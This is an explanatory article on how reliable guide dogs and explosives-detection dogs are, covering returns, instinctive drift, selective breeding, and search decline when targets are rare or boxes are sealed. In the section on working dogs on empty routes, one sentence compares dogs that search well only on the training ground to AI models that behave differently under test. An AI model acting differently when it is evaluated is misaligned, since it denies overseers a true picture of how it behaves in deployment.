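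Handlers returned 26 of the 43 dogs mainly for their behavior, 14 for their health, and three because of the handler's circumstances, such as a partner who didn't want a dog in the house. Of the 26, nine behaved badly at home or in company and 17 had problems at work. Six of the 17 were distracted by other dogs or aggressive toward them, and only two were returned mainly because they were bad at specific guiding tasks.

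Handlers found guiding less reliable than this suggests. They complained about specific guiding tasks in about 30% of the dogs, including one that didn't reliably stop at the end of the pavement. They also complained of distraction, mostly by other dogs, in 28%, and of scavenging and similar interest in food in 25%. About 5% chased cats. Instinctive behavior is therefore common in working guide dogs, but handlers mostly live with it, and it rarely gets bad enough to end the partnership. Unlike the Brelands' pig, which could not earn its food once it had started rooting, a guide dog that scavenges can still guide its handler.

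Handlers described 31 of the 118 dogs as mismatched and returned 23 of those. They also returned 20 dogs that they considered good matches, 12 of them because of unexpected illness. Some mismatches were clearly a matter of fit, since a dog that walks too fast for one person may suit another. But handlers also described nearly all of the 26 dogs they returned for bad behavior as mismatched, so their judgments can't separate poor fit from faults in the dog. Of those 26 dogs, 24 had more than one bad habit.

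Giving the dog to a new handler is a better test. Twenty of the dogs had already been returned by an earlier handler, and 15 of these eventually succeeded with someone else. Four of the 15 failed with the first new handler and succeeded with a later one, which suggests that the match mattered. Another dog scavenged with both its old handler and its new one, so the problem there was probably the dog. The 75% success rate probably makes the dogs look better than they are, though. Some had been returned only because their first handler fell ill or moved abroad, and schools presumably don't rematch the worst dogs.

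Returns also depend on what handlers expect. They returned 41% of second dogs, 28% of first dogs and 20% of third dogs. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could be chance, but second dogs worked for significantly less time than first dogs. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that people compare a boisterous young second dog with their memory of the first one in its calm old age. They also cite a 1976 study in which handlers returned dogs for behavior about half as often as in their own study, which may mean that earlier handlers put up with more.

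### From 100 puppies to retirement

All these dogs had already qualified, and most puppies never do. Guide Dogs' *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2024) records that the charity bred 1,379 puppies in 2024, kept 123 for breeding and placed the other 1,256 with volunteers. It also records that 81% of these puppies went on to formal training and that the charity created 518 new partnerships that year.

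Scaled down, that means:

- 100 puppies are born, and 9 become breeding dogs
- 91 go to volunteers, and 74 of them enter formal training
- 38 start work with a handler
- 27 of the 38 retire normally, 5 leave early because of their health and 6 because of their behavior

The last line applies the British withdrawal rates for 1994 to 2013. The other lines mix dogs of different ages, because a dog that started work in 2024 was born around 2022, and some of the 518 partnerships may involve a dog with its second handler. Still, 38 is about typical for the industry. IGDF members produced 7,230 puppies in 2023 and trained 36% as many guide dogs (2,600) in 2025. Guiding Eyes for the Blind (2023), an American school, has more than 500 puppies a year and places 150 guide dogs. The Seeing Eye's *Our Mission* (2026) reports about 500 puppies and up to 230 partnerships.

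At the same rates, chasing would end the career of one guide dog for about every 190 puppies born. But 53 of the 100 puppies drop out before they guide anyone. According to *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers*, behavior accounts for 65% to 77% of the dogs that fail or are disqualified from assistance work. If that holds here, schools reject about 34 to 41 of the 100 for behavior before qualification and withdraw only 6 afterwards.

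The 83% retirement rate therefore describes only dogs that passed strict selection. *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs* found that schools released the worst performers at successive stages of a dog's upbringing, so later records included a larger share of successful dogs. Schools don't generally publish how many of the rejected dogs chased things or scavenged, so there is no way to know how often drift would have appeared if every trained dog had gone to work. The Brelands' 20% failure rate for capsule-vending chickens should be compared with that unknown rate, not with the 1.6%.

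Qualification rates also depend partly on how success is defined. The Seeing Eye reports a 60% success rate for dogs that enter formal training, but counts breeding dogs as successes. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) also counts breeding dogs, and found that 314 of 990 dogs (32%) assessed at the same point at an Israeli school succeeded. Among organizations that train assistance dogs for other jobs, *Decoding the path to success* found rates from 36% to 71%, and attributed much of the spread to differences in the work the dogs were meant for. A school can raise its rate by breeding better puppies or by passing dogs that a stricter school would reject. Certification ought to limit the latter, but *Balancing Objectivity and Welfare* notes that the rules vary considerably between European countries.

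### Mistakes on the street

None of these studies measured how often a working guide dog makes a dangerous mistake, and that rate can't be inferred from the length of a dog's career. A dog that crosses ten streets a day for eight and a half years makes about 31,000 crossings. If it failed to react to a dangerous car once in every 10,000 crossings, it would fail about three times in its career. It could still retire with a perfect record if the handler heard the car or the driver braked each time. A dog that failed ten times as often might well complete a full career too.

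Four of the 118 New Zealand dogs died in accidents, but Lloyd and colleagues don't report what happened or whether the dogs were guiding at the time. *Interference with the Work of* (2024), a survey of guide dog handlers, cites a 2011 survey in which 83% of respondents had experienced aggressive interference by another dog, mostly on public sidewalks. Such encounters may account for some of the withdrawals for fear. If so, the British records attribute some withdrawals to the guide dog's behavior when another dog caused the problem.

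In *Many Pros and a Little Cons*, Glintborg, Trettvik and colleagues (2025) interviewed six Danes who had recently received their first guide dog, and all six said they felt safer. One, who had previously tripped at a train station, now relied on a dog that consistently found the stairs, where it expected a treat. But interviews with six satisfied volunteers don't show how often their dogs make mistakes, and a blind handler may never learn of a mistake that had no consequences.

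The schools' advice suggests they don't assume the rate is zero. Pilot Dogs tells its handlers to use crossings with pedestrian lights even if it means a detour, to wear light colors at night, and to accept help from passers-by on roads they would normally cross alone.

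## What selective breeding adds to training

Guide dog schools choose which dogs to breed as well as which puppies to train. Breeders argue that breeding achieves something training can't. Trainers have to work around an animal's existing instincts, as the Brelands did by changing the act, the equipment or the species. Breeders can change those instincts over several generations, so that a dog is inclined to do much of the job before training. Drift requires a strong instinct close to the trained act, so a breeder could prevent it by weakening that instinct or strengthening one that supports the trained behavior.

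### Hunting with some steps missing

A wolf inherits a sequence of hunting behaviors. It turns toward moving prey, then stalks, chases, grabs, kills and eats it. *Selecting Dogs for Explosives Detection* (Lazarowski, Waggoner and colleagues, 2020) describes how breeders have exaggerated some of these steps in dogs and suppressed others. Border collies stalk and chase intensely. Spaniels and retrievers, bred to help hunters, chase and grab but don't kill. German shepherds bred for protection work turn, chase and bite. Livestock-guarding dogs show none of the sequence, which helps explain why farmers can leave them with sheep.

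A retriever's job is similar to the one the Brelands' pigs failed. It has to pick up something associated with food, carry it to a person and give it up. The pigs' strongest urge near the coin was to root, whereas a retriever's strongest urge near a dead bird is to pick it up and carry it. Breeders have also weakened the retriever's urge to eat the bird, as a wolf would.

The instinct can also supply the reward. Many working dogs will search for the chance to play with a toy, which still works as a reward when the dog is full. Lazarowski and colleagues think that pointing in pointers is so strongly controlled by genes that it probably needs no outside reward. A behavior that a dog finds rewarding in itself should be less prone to extinction.

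They also describe something that looks like drift in retrievers. Some dogs hold an object gently only because trainers taught them to, and this hold is likely to decay over time. A dog with a strong natural desire to possess the object will keep hold of it, but will start thrashing and chewing it if nobody intervenes. So the inherited behavior lasts longer but goes further than the handler wants. They have more than 20 years' experience of breeding detection dogs, but they give no figures to support this judgment.

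A self-rewarding instinct also gives the handler less control. A collie that loves to chase is rewarded whether it chases the sheep toward the pen or away from it, and the handler can't withhold that reward the way the Brelands' machines withheld food.

Guiding doesn't correspond to any step of the hunt. A guide dog has to ignore cats and food, so schools want a dog with less interest in hunting. They also want one that isn't easily frightened. How far they can breed for these traits depends on how much of the variation in them among dogs is inherited.

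### The breeder's equation

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to inherited differences. It runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't measure how far genes are responsible for the trait. Rooting is innate in pigs, but if every pig rooted equally, the heritability of rooting would be zero, and a breeder couldn't select for pigs that root less.

The breeder's equation predicts how much a population changes when people choose the parents:

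response per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents are above the population's average, and the response is how far their offspring are above it. Part of the parents' advantage comes from upbringing and luck, which their puppies don't inherit, so the response is smaller than the differential.

Evans (2015), in *Genetic evaluation of guide dogs in the UK*, writes that testers at the Swedish Dog Training Centre put each service dog through seven unfamiliar situations at 15 to 20 months old and scored traits such as courage and ability to cooperate. Caron-Lormier and colleagues cite a heritability of 0.24 for these tests and call it high.

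Suppose a school breeds from the best 38% of its dogs. On a bell curve, those dogs average about one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) above the mean. Their puppies will then average about 0.24 × 1 = 0.24 standard deviations above the old mean. If the school does this five times, the total gain is about 1.2 standard deviations.

Suppose also that half the dogs pass at the start, so the pass mark is at the mean. If the mark stays fixed while the whole curve moves up, the pass rate rises to 59% after one generation, then to 68%, 76%, 83% and 88% over the next four generations.

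This calculation assumes that:

- passing depends on a single trait with a bell-shaped distribution
- the heritability and the spread of scores stay the same, although selection tends to use up inherited variation
- the school can find parents one standard deviation above the new mean every time
- no dogs join from outside, and the puppies' upbringing and the pass mark don't change

The result is also sensitive to heritability. At 0.09, five generations would raise the pass rate only to 67%.

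How much a breed improves depends on how strictly breeders select, as well as on heritability. *A behaviour test on German Shepherd dogs* (Ruefenacht, Gebhardt-Henrich and colleagues, 2002) analyzed Swiss tests of 3,497 dogs and estimated heritabilities from 0.09 to 0.24. The breed had still improved only modestly in 25 years, mainly because just 8% of dogs failed the test. If breeders used the other 92% equally, the parents averaged only 0.16 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a heritability of 0.24, that gives a gain of 0.04 standard deviations per generation.

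Schools can be much choosier, since the British charity keeps only about 9% of its puppies for breeding. But they select for many traits at once. If a school required parents to be in the best 38% on each of three unrelated traits, only about 5% of its dogs would qualify.

### What the schools have achieved

The Royal Guide Dogs for the Blind Association of Australia bred some of its puppies and accepted others as gifts from the public. Volunteers raised both kinds from the age of 6 to 12 weeks, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. Goddard and Beilharz (1982), in *Genetic and Environmental Factors Affecting the Suitability of Dogs as Guide Dogs*, studied 1,031 of these dogs, born between 1963 and 1975. About 38% of the puppies the association bred succeeded, compared with 19% of the donated ones. Most of the difference came from fearfulness, the main trait the association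 had selected against. It rejected 27% of its own dogs for fear and 44% of the donated dogs.

The two groups may have had different experiences in their first weeks. Goddard and Beilharz doubted that this explained the gap, because the donated puppies had probably received more handling, which should have helped them. More disappointingly, the gap didn't grow. The association kept bringing in breeding dogs from the general Labrador population, so it was largely repeating the first generation of selection.

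Functional Breeding's *Heritability of Behavior in Service Dogs*, a summary of work by Erik Wilsson and Per-Erik Sundgren, reports that male German shepherds bred by the Swedish program scored differently from privately bred males on eight of nine traits, all except sharpness, a tendency to react aggressively. All the dogs had lived in private homes since they were eight weeks old, so the difference probably comes from their genes or their first weeks.

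The clearest long-run success of selective breeding is in a physical trait, hip quality. *Advancing Genetic Selection and Behavioral Genomics of Working Dogs Through Collaborative Science* (Chen, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that after eight generations of selection at The Seeing Eye, the share of dogs with excellent hips rose from 34% to 93% in German shepherds and from 43% to 94% in Labradors. If hip quality follows a bell curve, those are gains of 0.24 and 0.22 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the rate in the worked example. Breeders can therefore achieve the steady gains the equation predicts when they can measure the trait on an X-ray.

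Behavior has changed more slowly. Chen and colleagues also describe Guiding Eyes for the Blind, which uses estimated breeding values. These are predictions of what a dog will pass on, calculated from its own records and those of its relatives. Over about two decades, the school went from 4.8 puppies born per successful dog to 3.6, so its success rate rose from 21% to 28%. This saves a lot of money and training time, but the shift is only about 0.22 standard deviations, less than one generation's gain in the worked example.

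There are several possible reasons. The school's first breeding values, in 2003, were for hips and elbows, and it had none for specific behaviors until 2014. Half of its current selection index, the combined score it uses to choose parents, still concerns health. The environment matters too. In 2017 a parvovirus outbreak shut down the program that gets young puppies used to noises and unfamiliar objects, and the number of dogs with moderate or severe fear of noise rose sharply.

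Success rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the dogs. Evans wrote in 2015 that about 70% of the dogs bred by the British charity became working guide dogs. The charity's 2024 accounts imply about 38 guide dogs for every 100 puppies born. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but even half of that fall would be too fast for genetic change to explain. A shortage of instructors would also lower the rate.

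### How heritable is a good guide dog?

Researchers disagree about how heritable success is, so schools can't yet work out how much further breeding might take them. Thorsrud, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits*, studied 844 Labradors from 26 years of records at The Seeing Eye. Hunt (2025), in *Genetic influences on puppy and juvenile guide dog behaviour*, used questionnaires about young dogs at the British guide dog charity. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* covers thousands of dogs from Guiding Eyes and an Australian school.

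| Dogs | Source | Heritability of success | Heritability of behavior traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guide dogs | Goddard and Beilharz | 0.44 | Fear 0.46; distraction by dogs 0.09 |
| Guiding Eyes | Chen and colleagues | 0.46 | Noise sensitivity 0.54; harness sensitivity 0.47; fear of objects 0.32 |
| The Seeing Eye | Thorsrud and colleagues | 0.04 | Distraction 0.18; trainability 0.15 |
| British charity | Hunt | – | Anxiety 0.29 at five months; all traits below 0.1 at eight and 12 months |
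| Guiding Eyes and Australian school | *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy* | – | 17 traits, from 0.08 to 0.21 |

The Seeing Eye's low figure for success partly reflects which dogs were sampled. Thorsrud and colleagues included only dogs that had reached a test six to eight weeks into formal training. The worst dogs had already left by then, which would hide much of the inherited difference between good and bad guide dogs. The Seeing Eye had also used breeding values since the early 1980s, which may have reduced the variation it started with.

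That can't fully explain the gap between the two sets of results involving Guiding Eyes, because the dogs overlap. The researchers used different tests, ages and statistical models, and the newer estimates are based on many more animals than Goddard and Beilharz's 394. So 0.1 to 0.2 is a safer guess for most behavior than 0.4 or 0.5. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy* also raises the possibility that past selection has narrowed the variation in its dogs.

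Small samples also make heritability estimates imprecise. *Genetic dissection of behavioral traits related to successful training*, a study of drug detection dogs, puts the heritability of qualifying at 0.84 in German shepherds and 0.17 in Labradors. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.3, so they can't show whether the breeds really differ.

For drift, the heritability of hunting and distraction matters more than the heritability of fear. Goddard and Beilharz estimated the heritability of distraction by other dogs at only 0.09, but they point out that the association rejected few dogs for this, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Evans gives Wilsson and Sundgren's estimate for prey drive in Labradors as 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because generations of retriever breeding have left little variation in it. In border collies, *Genetisk och etologisk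 analys av vallningsbeteende hos border collie*, a Swedish study of herding, found heritabilities so high that breeders could choose parents for several traits just by watching the dogs work. Breeders can clearly change hunting behavior, but the best evidence comes from jobs that use it. The evidence that guide dog schools have bred it out is much weaker.

### Foxes and wolves

Working dogs always get both breeding and training, so their records can't fully separate the effects of the two. A Russian experiment with silver foxes isolates the effect of breeding, because the researchers bred the animals for tameness and did not train them. Dmitri Belyaev started the experiment in 1959, and Lyudmila Trut was still leading it 59 years later (Dugatkin, 2018, *The silver fox domestication experiment*).

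By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the researchers had to add a new category, the "domesticated elite". These foxes began whimpering for attention and sniffing and licking people, as dogs do, before they were a month old. They made up 2% of the sixth generation, Trut recalls in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. A Medley of Potpourri's *Domesticated red fox* (2020), which reprints an earlier account by the researchers, gives 18% for the tenth generation, 35% for the twentieth and 70% to 80% later.

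Tame mother foxes might have made their pups tame by how they raised them, or in the womb. The researchers tested this by giving newborn pups to other mothers and by transplanting embryos. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* reports that these experiments, together with crosses between tame and aggressive foxes, showed that the difference in behavior was genetic.

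The fox results are good evidence that selection alone can change how an animal reacts to people. They also show that the pace can differ greatly from the worked example. If tameness follows a bell curve and the elite category stayed the same, the foxes gained about 0.28 standard deviations per generation between the sixth and the tenth, but only about 0.05 between the tenth and the twentieth. The researchers simplified the problem by selecting for one trait that they could score directly, and the foxes had no job to do. Even a tame fox would need training to do a task such as stopping at a curb.

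Hand-raised wolves are the opposite case, with a dog's upbringing but not its ancestry. In a 2003 experiment led by the ethologist Ádám Miklósi, hand-raised wolves and pet dogs learned to get food by opening a bin or pulling a rope. When the experimenters made the tasks impossible, the dogs soon looked back at the person with them, while the wolves mostly kept trying on their own. People had raised both groups, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation, though the experiment involved few animals. Thousands of years of breeding seem to have made dogs quicker to turn to people, which would make them easier to train and correct. The experiment doesn't show that a few generations of breeding at a guide dog school could do as much.

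### Breeding for the test

Bob Bailey's rule that trainers get what they reinforce, not what they want, has an equivalent in breeding. Around 2010, the only behavior Guiding Eyes considered when choosing parents was whether a dog had passed its guide training. Chen and colleagues found that this seemingly sensible criterion favored dogs that were easy to control, many of them because they were excessively sensitive to touch. This sensitivity became more common with selection. The trend reversed after the school started scoring body sensitivity separately and added it to its selection index.

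Guiding Eyes could fix this because it had noticed the side effect and could measure it. Its pass rate alone would not have shown the problem.

Puppy tests have been a poor basis for selection because they measured heritable traits that did not predict how dogs would perform as adults. The Institute of Canine Biology describes more than ten years of records from one guide dog center that chose parents by their scores as puppies. Later puppies did better on the tests but were no more likely to become guide dogs. *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* describes a test given at six weeks, in which four of the 11 traits were moderately heritable but did not predict success in training. Evans reports that Wilsson and Sundgren found no correlation between the scores of 554 German shepherds at eight weeks and their scores as adults.

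Testing later helps because an older dog's behavior is closer to what the school wants, but the school must then raise many more dogs before it can choose among them. Even a good adult test covers only a few hours of a dog's life, and the British dogs that left work because of fear or a loss of willingness to work had all passed one.

Breeding for one desirable trait can also worsen another. Evans found negative genetic correlations between three pairs of traits in the British charity's Labradors: confidence and distraction, calmness and eagerness, and eagerness and interaction with people. This means that genes that improve one trait in a pair tend to worsen the other. A school that breeds for bolder dogs may therefore get more distractible ones. Goddard and Beilharz saw a similar pattern between the sexes. The association rejected fewer males than females for fear but more for distraction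 by other dogs. This matters for drift because fear is the trait that schools have reduced most convincingly, and the result may be more interest in cats and other dogs.

A selection index can handle such conflicts by giving each trait a weight, but each trait will improve more slowly than if it were selected alone. Breeding from a small group of excellent dogs also makes later generations more closely related. At Guiding Eyes, the average inbreeding coefficient, which estimates how much of a dog's DNA is the same from both parents because they share ancestors, rose from 3.4% to 16% in eight generations. Breeding with outside dogs would restore variety, but it also reduces the gains, as the Australian association found.

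Instincts still distract The Seeing Eye's dogs after decades of selective breeding. Its trainers rate how much each dog's instincts interfere with its concentration, on a scale that starts at "No Distraction". None of the 844 Labradors in Thorsrud and colleagues' study received that rating, and trainers rated 384 (45%) above average or high for distraction. The trainers also rate how capable a handler each dog needs, and the dogs with the strongest instincts go to people who can control them.

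## Whether detection dogs keep searching when finds are rare or conditions new

A guide dog's handler can reward it at every curb, dozens of times a day. An explosives dog may search luggage and stadiums for years without finding a bomb, so it gets far fewer rewards. If trained behavior depends on rewards, it should fade sooner in detection dogs than in guide dogs. Detection dogs are also easier to test, because researchers can hide a known number of targets and count how many the dogs find.

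### Searching and alerting

Researchers often describe detection work as a chain with two links. On the handler's command, the dog searches until it smells a target. It then alerts, for example by sitting down or holding its nose still, and gets food or a toy. The target's smell is the cue for the alert and also a conditioned reinforcer for the search, like the click in clicker training, because a reward regularly follows it.

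Rare targets affect the two links, searching and alerting, differently. A dog that finds explosives and alerts is rewarded every time, so the alert stays strong even if this happens only a few times a year. Searching is rewarded only when there is a target to find. If 90 of 100 training searches contain a target but only one of 100 searches at work does, the share of searches rewarded falls from 90% to 1%. Extinction should therefore weaken searching but not alerting, leaving a dog that still recognizes explosives but no longer looks for them properly.

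This would not be instinctive drift, because the dog would stop searching only after searching had stopped paying.

### An experiment with two rooms

Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues tested this prediction at Texas Tech University on 18 mixed-breed dogs from shelters and rescue groups, in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (2023). Each dog faced a panel with three holes. In some trials, a machine blew the smell of smokeless powder, a common target for explosives dogs, through one hole and the smells of harmless items, such as cotton gauze or gloves, through the other two. In the rest, all three smells came from harmless items.

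A dog alerted by holding its nose in a hole for four seconds, and a correct alert earned a treat. If there was no powder, the dog was supposed to sniff all three holes and move away, which earned no treat. Failing to finish within 45 seconds counted as an error. A computer chose the smells, scored the responses and released the treats, so the experimenter could not reveal the answer to the dog.

Every day the dogs did 40 trials in each of two nearly identical rooms. For the first five days, both rooms had powder in 90% of trials, and the dogs found about 95% of it. The researchers then cut the powder to 10% of trials in one room, which represented a workplace, and kept it at 90% in the other, which represented a training ground. After five days they returned the work room to 90%.

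| | Training room, 90% of trials with powder | Work room, 10% of trials with powder | Work room, back at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 94% | 47% | 95% |
| Trials in which the dog ran out of time | 3% | 53% | 2% |
| Time before the first sniff | 8 seconds | 26 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trials with a false alert | 3% | 13% | 1% |
| Alerts when the dog sniffed the powder | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The dogs missed 53% of the powder in the work room and ran out of time on 53% of trials there, so nearly all the misses came from dogs that did not finish searching. When they did put their noses to the powder, they alerted as reliably as before. The rise in false alerts is less clear evidence that the dogs changed, because a dog had more chances to alert at a wrong hole when there was no powder to find, as in most of the work room's trials.

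Aviles-Rosa and colleagues also checked whether the dogs were listening for the click of a valve instead of smelling the powder. They disconnected the odor jars and ran the machine as usual, and the dogs' accuracy fell to 12%.

Seventeen of the 18 dogs fell below the 85% pass mark in their first session with rare targets, and all of them recovered in the first session after the powder came back. Such a quick recovery means they still knew how to search. They had learned which room was worth searching, and they kept working well in the training room on the same days.

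Nine of the 18 dogs stayed below 40% correct in the work room all week. The other nine tended to improve. Four were back at the pass mark by the fifth day, and one of these, Edna, hardly declined at all. Agencies could perhaps choose dogs for this persistence, though none of these studies tested whether it lasts or runs in families.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The dogs had only about a month of training, they worked off the leash, the drop from 90% to 10% was sudden, and they were not bred for searching. Breeders might hope that a dog who loves hunting for its own sake would keep searching without rewards.

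### Working dogs on empty routes

Two earlier experiments used working dogs, and their breeding did not prevent a decline in searching. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel led explosives-detection dogs along two similar paths. One path always had five explosives on it and the other had none. Within the first session, the dogs began walking slowly along the empty path instead of trotting or running. When the researchers later hid explosives there, the dogs had difficulty finding them, although they still searched the other path well.

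The dogs that Gazit and colleagues studied did not recover quickly. The researchers put only one explosive on the formerly empty path every four sessions, which Aviles-Rosa and colleagues think was too few to restore the dogs' searching. The rate of finds at an airport is probably much closer to that than to the 90% rate that restored the Texas dogs' searching.

*Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies* (Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues, 2015) reports a six-week study of 21 dogs. All the dogs learned to find three explosives and one harmless substance, then moved to a separate location that served as their workplace. One group never found anything there, another found the harmless substance, and a third found explosives. During the six weeks, every dog also had two days of refresher training elsewhere, with rewards for all four smells.

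The dogs that found nothing searched much less carefully. When the researchers later hid explosives in the workplace, half of these dogs missed them, according to a summary by Aviles-Rosa and colleagues. The group needed six searches with explosives present to catch up with the others.

The refresher days kept the dogs in practice with the smells but did not keep them searching at work, presumably because the dogs had learned that there was nothing to find there. This is the most worrying detail for anyone who runs a dog unit, because an agency that tests its dogs only on its own training ground could get excellent scores from dogs that barely search at the airport. Developers of AI models have a similar problem when a model behaves differently under test.

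Rare targets may also affect what a dog does after it has sniffed one. Edwards, Giezen and Browne (2022), in *Influences of indication response requirement and target prevalence on dogs' performance*, trained four dogs to detect the chemical amyl acetate without a handler. As the chemical became rarer, the dogs could still tell it from other smells equally well, but they became more inclined to report that it was absent, as people do when they look for rare things.

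This result and the Texas dogs' 98% could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A dog that tends to judge the target absent will still alert to a strong smell but will mostly miss faint or doubtful ones. The Texas dogs had their noses in a stream of air from 10 grams of powder. Dogs may therefore keep alerting to rare targets only when those targets are easy to recognize, though four dogs are too few to settle this.

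### How to keep dogs searching

The simplest remedy is to plant something for the dogs to find. Hiding real explosives in a busy terminal is dangerous and difficult to organize, so Porritt and colleagues tested a harmless substance, vanillin, which is the main smell of vanilla. Dogs that found only vanillin at work went on detecting explosives as well as they had before, rather than learning to look for vanilla and ignore bombs.

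Maughan, Gadberry and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating canines*, recommend 1-bromooctane as a standard substance for this sort of use. It isn't known to occur in drugs or explosives and is very rare in everyday surroundings, so a dog that alerts to it has almost certainly found the handler's sample. A handler can also use it before a search to check that the dog is ready to work. Scientists proposed it in 2013, but few handlers have adopted it. Wide use would make it less rare, and Maughan and colleagues suggest developing alternatives in case it contaminates the places where dogs work.

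Even harmless targets aren't always practical, because they can alarm the public, agencies may not have the staff to plant them, and some private venues don't allow them. In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II*, DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues therefore tried two substitutes on the same 18 dogs, treating nine and using the other nine as controls.

The first substitute was free food after about two-thirds of the trials in the work room, whatever the dog had just done. The dogs given free food responded somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they tended to give more false alerts. Bailey's rule that you get what you reinforce would predict this, since some of the food followed mistakes. The second substitute was a tone the dogs had learned to associate with food. It did not improve their accuracy, and they were more likely to run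 out of time while it was playing.

Getting the dogs used to rare targets worked better, which fits the idea that occasional rewards sustain a behavior better than constant ones. Yet in a 2020 survey of 38 professional handlers, three-quarters ran at most one search without a target per training session.

In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues started nine of the Texas dogs with powder in 80% of trials. Each time a dog got at least 85% right in two sessions in a row, they lowered that share by ten percentage points, until it reached 20%. The other nine dogs stayed at 90%. After this work in the training room, the researchers tested both groups in the work room, with powder in 10% of trials. The dogs that had practiced with rare targets found 98% of the powder, compared with 71% for the other dogs,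 and ran out of time on 7% of trials, compared with 35%.

The 98% leaves out one of the nine trained dogs, Pumpkin, who stopped performing in both rooms during the test. Anyone using the method would still need to identify the dogs for which it fails. The untrained dogs' 71% was also well above the 47% that all 18 dogs managed the first time, so having met rare targets before probably helps and may account for part of the trained dogs' improvement.

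DeChant and colleagues then tried a shorter version on 23 certified explosives dogs, which worked with their own handlers and searched six boxes. At first, with a target in 10% of trials, the teams got only about two-thirds of the trials right. They rarely ran out of time, probably because the handlers kept sending the dogs back to boxes the dogs had searched badly. Their main mistake was false alerts, which occurred in more than a quarter of trials.

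Over the next three days, 12 of these dogs practiced with fewer and fewer targets and 11 practiced with targets in 90% of trials. Then all of them did 60 trials with very few targets. The dogs that had practiced with rare targets got 92% of trials right and gave false alerts on 8%, compared with 82% and 17% for the others.

Those 60 trials contained only three targets, so each group faced about 35 targets across all its teams. The published averages imply that the teams trained on rare targets wrongly declared all six boxes clear twice in total, and the other teams once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this training reduces false alerts in working dogs, but no evidence that it helps them find more explosives. The researchers expect any dog to stop searching eventually if it never finds anything, and suggest combining this training with harmless targets for the dogs to find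 at work.

### The test that no team passed

Detection dogs can also have trouble for reasons other than rare finds. For *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues tested 56 working explosives teams from police forces, government agencies and private companies in 2024 and 2025. They spent two days each at an office building, a university and a prison in different parts of the United States.

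The test followed a national standard published in 2022. It includes searches of rooms, vehicles, parcels and luggage, and a line-up of boxes in which each team must pick out six explosives. To pass, a team must find at least 90% of the explosives and alert to fewer than 10% of the harmless items. The researchers added scenarios meant to resemble real work, such as a group of people carrying bags, one of which held a pressure cooker with traces of explosive.

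None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day passed. The best team found 88% of the explosives with a false alert rate of 6%. Seven others found more than 70%, and 36 found half or fewer.

Targets were common during the test, so their rarity there can't explain this. Each parcel search, for example, had explosives in two of ten boxes. The 90% requirement isn't unusual either. One American police-dog association requires 91.6% and allows a single miss, and many of these teams had presumably passed a similar test.

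Karpinsky and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The standard is stricter than most, with larger rooms and an odor line-up that some other tests leave out.
- Four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain, so some dogs may smell them only once or twice a year.
- The days were long and often hot, and the dogs may have become tired or frustrated.
- Handlers may have been nervous about an unfamiliar test.

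Some of the results support the explanation about access. At the first site, the teams' hit rate rose from 8% on the first day to 50% on the second for one explosive, and from 28% to 74% for another. But at the third site, the hit rate for one explosive fell from 92% to 35%, which more exposure can't explain.

The exam's design does not seem to explain the result. The eight best teams averaged 79% on the standard searches and 86% on the realistic scenarios, and weak teams were generally weak on both. The people running the test knew where the explosives were and might have unintentionally given handlers hints, but hints would have raised the scores. But the scenarios had the same organizers as the standard searches and a similar density of targets, so they can't show how the teams search on an ordinary day with nothing to find.

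### Sealed boxes

The parcel searches show that a small change in conditions can make trained dogs miss a target. At the first site, Karpinsky and colleagues filled the boxes with packing material and taped them shut. Only 1 of 20 teams found a particular explosive on the first day, and 8 of 12 found it on the second. At the university, the researchers folded the boxes shut without tape or packing, and 7 of 10 teams found the same explosive on the first day and all 10 on the second.

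The tape is an obvious possible explanation, and many handlers said they didn't normally train with closed boxes. But the taped and untaped boxes went to different teams in different places, and the teams at the university did better on the whole test. The packing material may also have mattered. Eight teams had dropped out of the taped search by the second day, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

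In a follow-up study, *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, some of the same researchers looked for the cause (Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues, 2026). They gave each of 13 certified teams ten taped boxes, one containing the explosive C4 and one containing TNT. The teams made 7 of 26 possible finds, or 27%. The researchers then put the same explosives in plastic boxes with holes drilled in the lids. All 13 dogs alerted to the C4, but only two alerted to the TNT.

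The dogs had a different weakness with each explosive. They knew the smell of C4, but eight of them missed it in a sealed box, either because of how they searched or because so little of the smell escaped. Most of the dogs didn't respond to TNT even when it was easy to smell. Handlers told the researchers they had little access to TNT.

Bunker and colleagues think ordinary training had taught the dogs a poor way to search parcels. In a loosely folded box, the smell comes out at the top, so a dog can find it by punching the middle of the lid with its nose or sweeping quickly across it. In a taped box, the smell leaks out at the seams and corners, which these dogs skipped. Some then left the boxes and searched the room, where they were used to finding things.

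The researchers gave the dogs a short lesson on TNT, then had them practice on taped boxes with slits cut in one corner. Handlers rewarded the dogs for sniffing at the slits, which the researchers made fewer and smaller as the dogs improved. Each dog had less than 30 minutes of training in a single day. Afterwards the teams found 16 of the 26 explosives, or 62% (the paper's abstract gives 61%). Eight teams improved, five stayed the same and none got worse.

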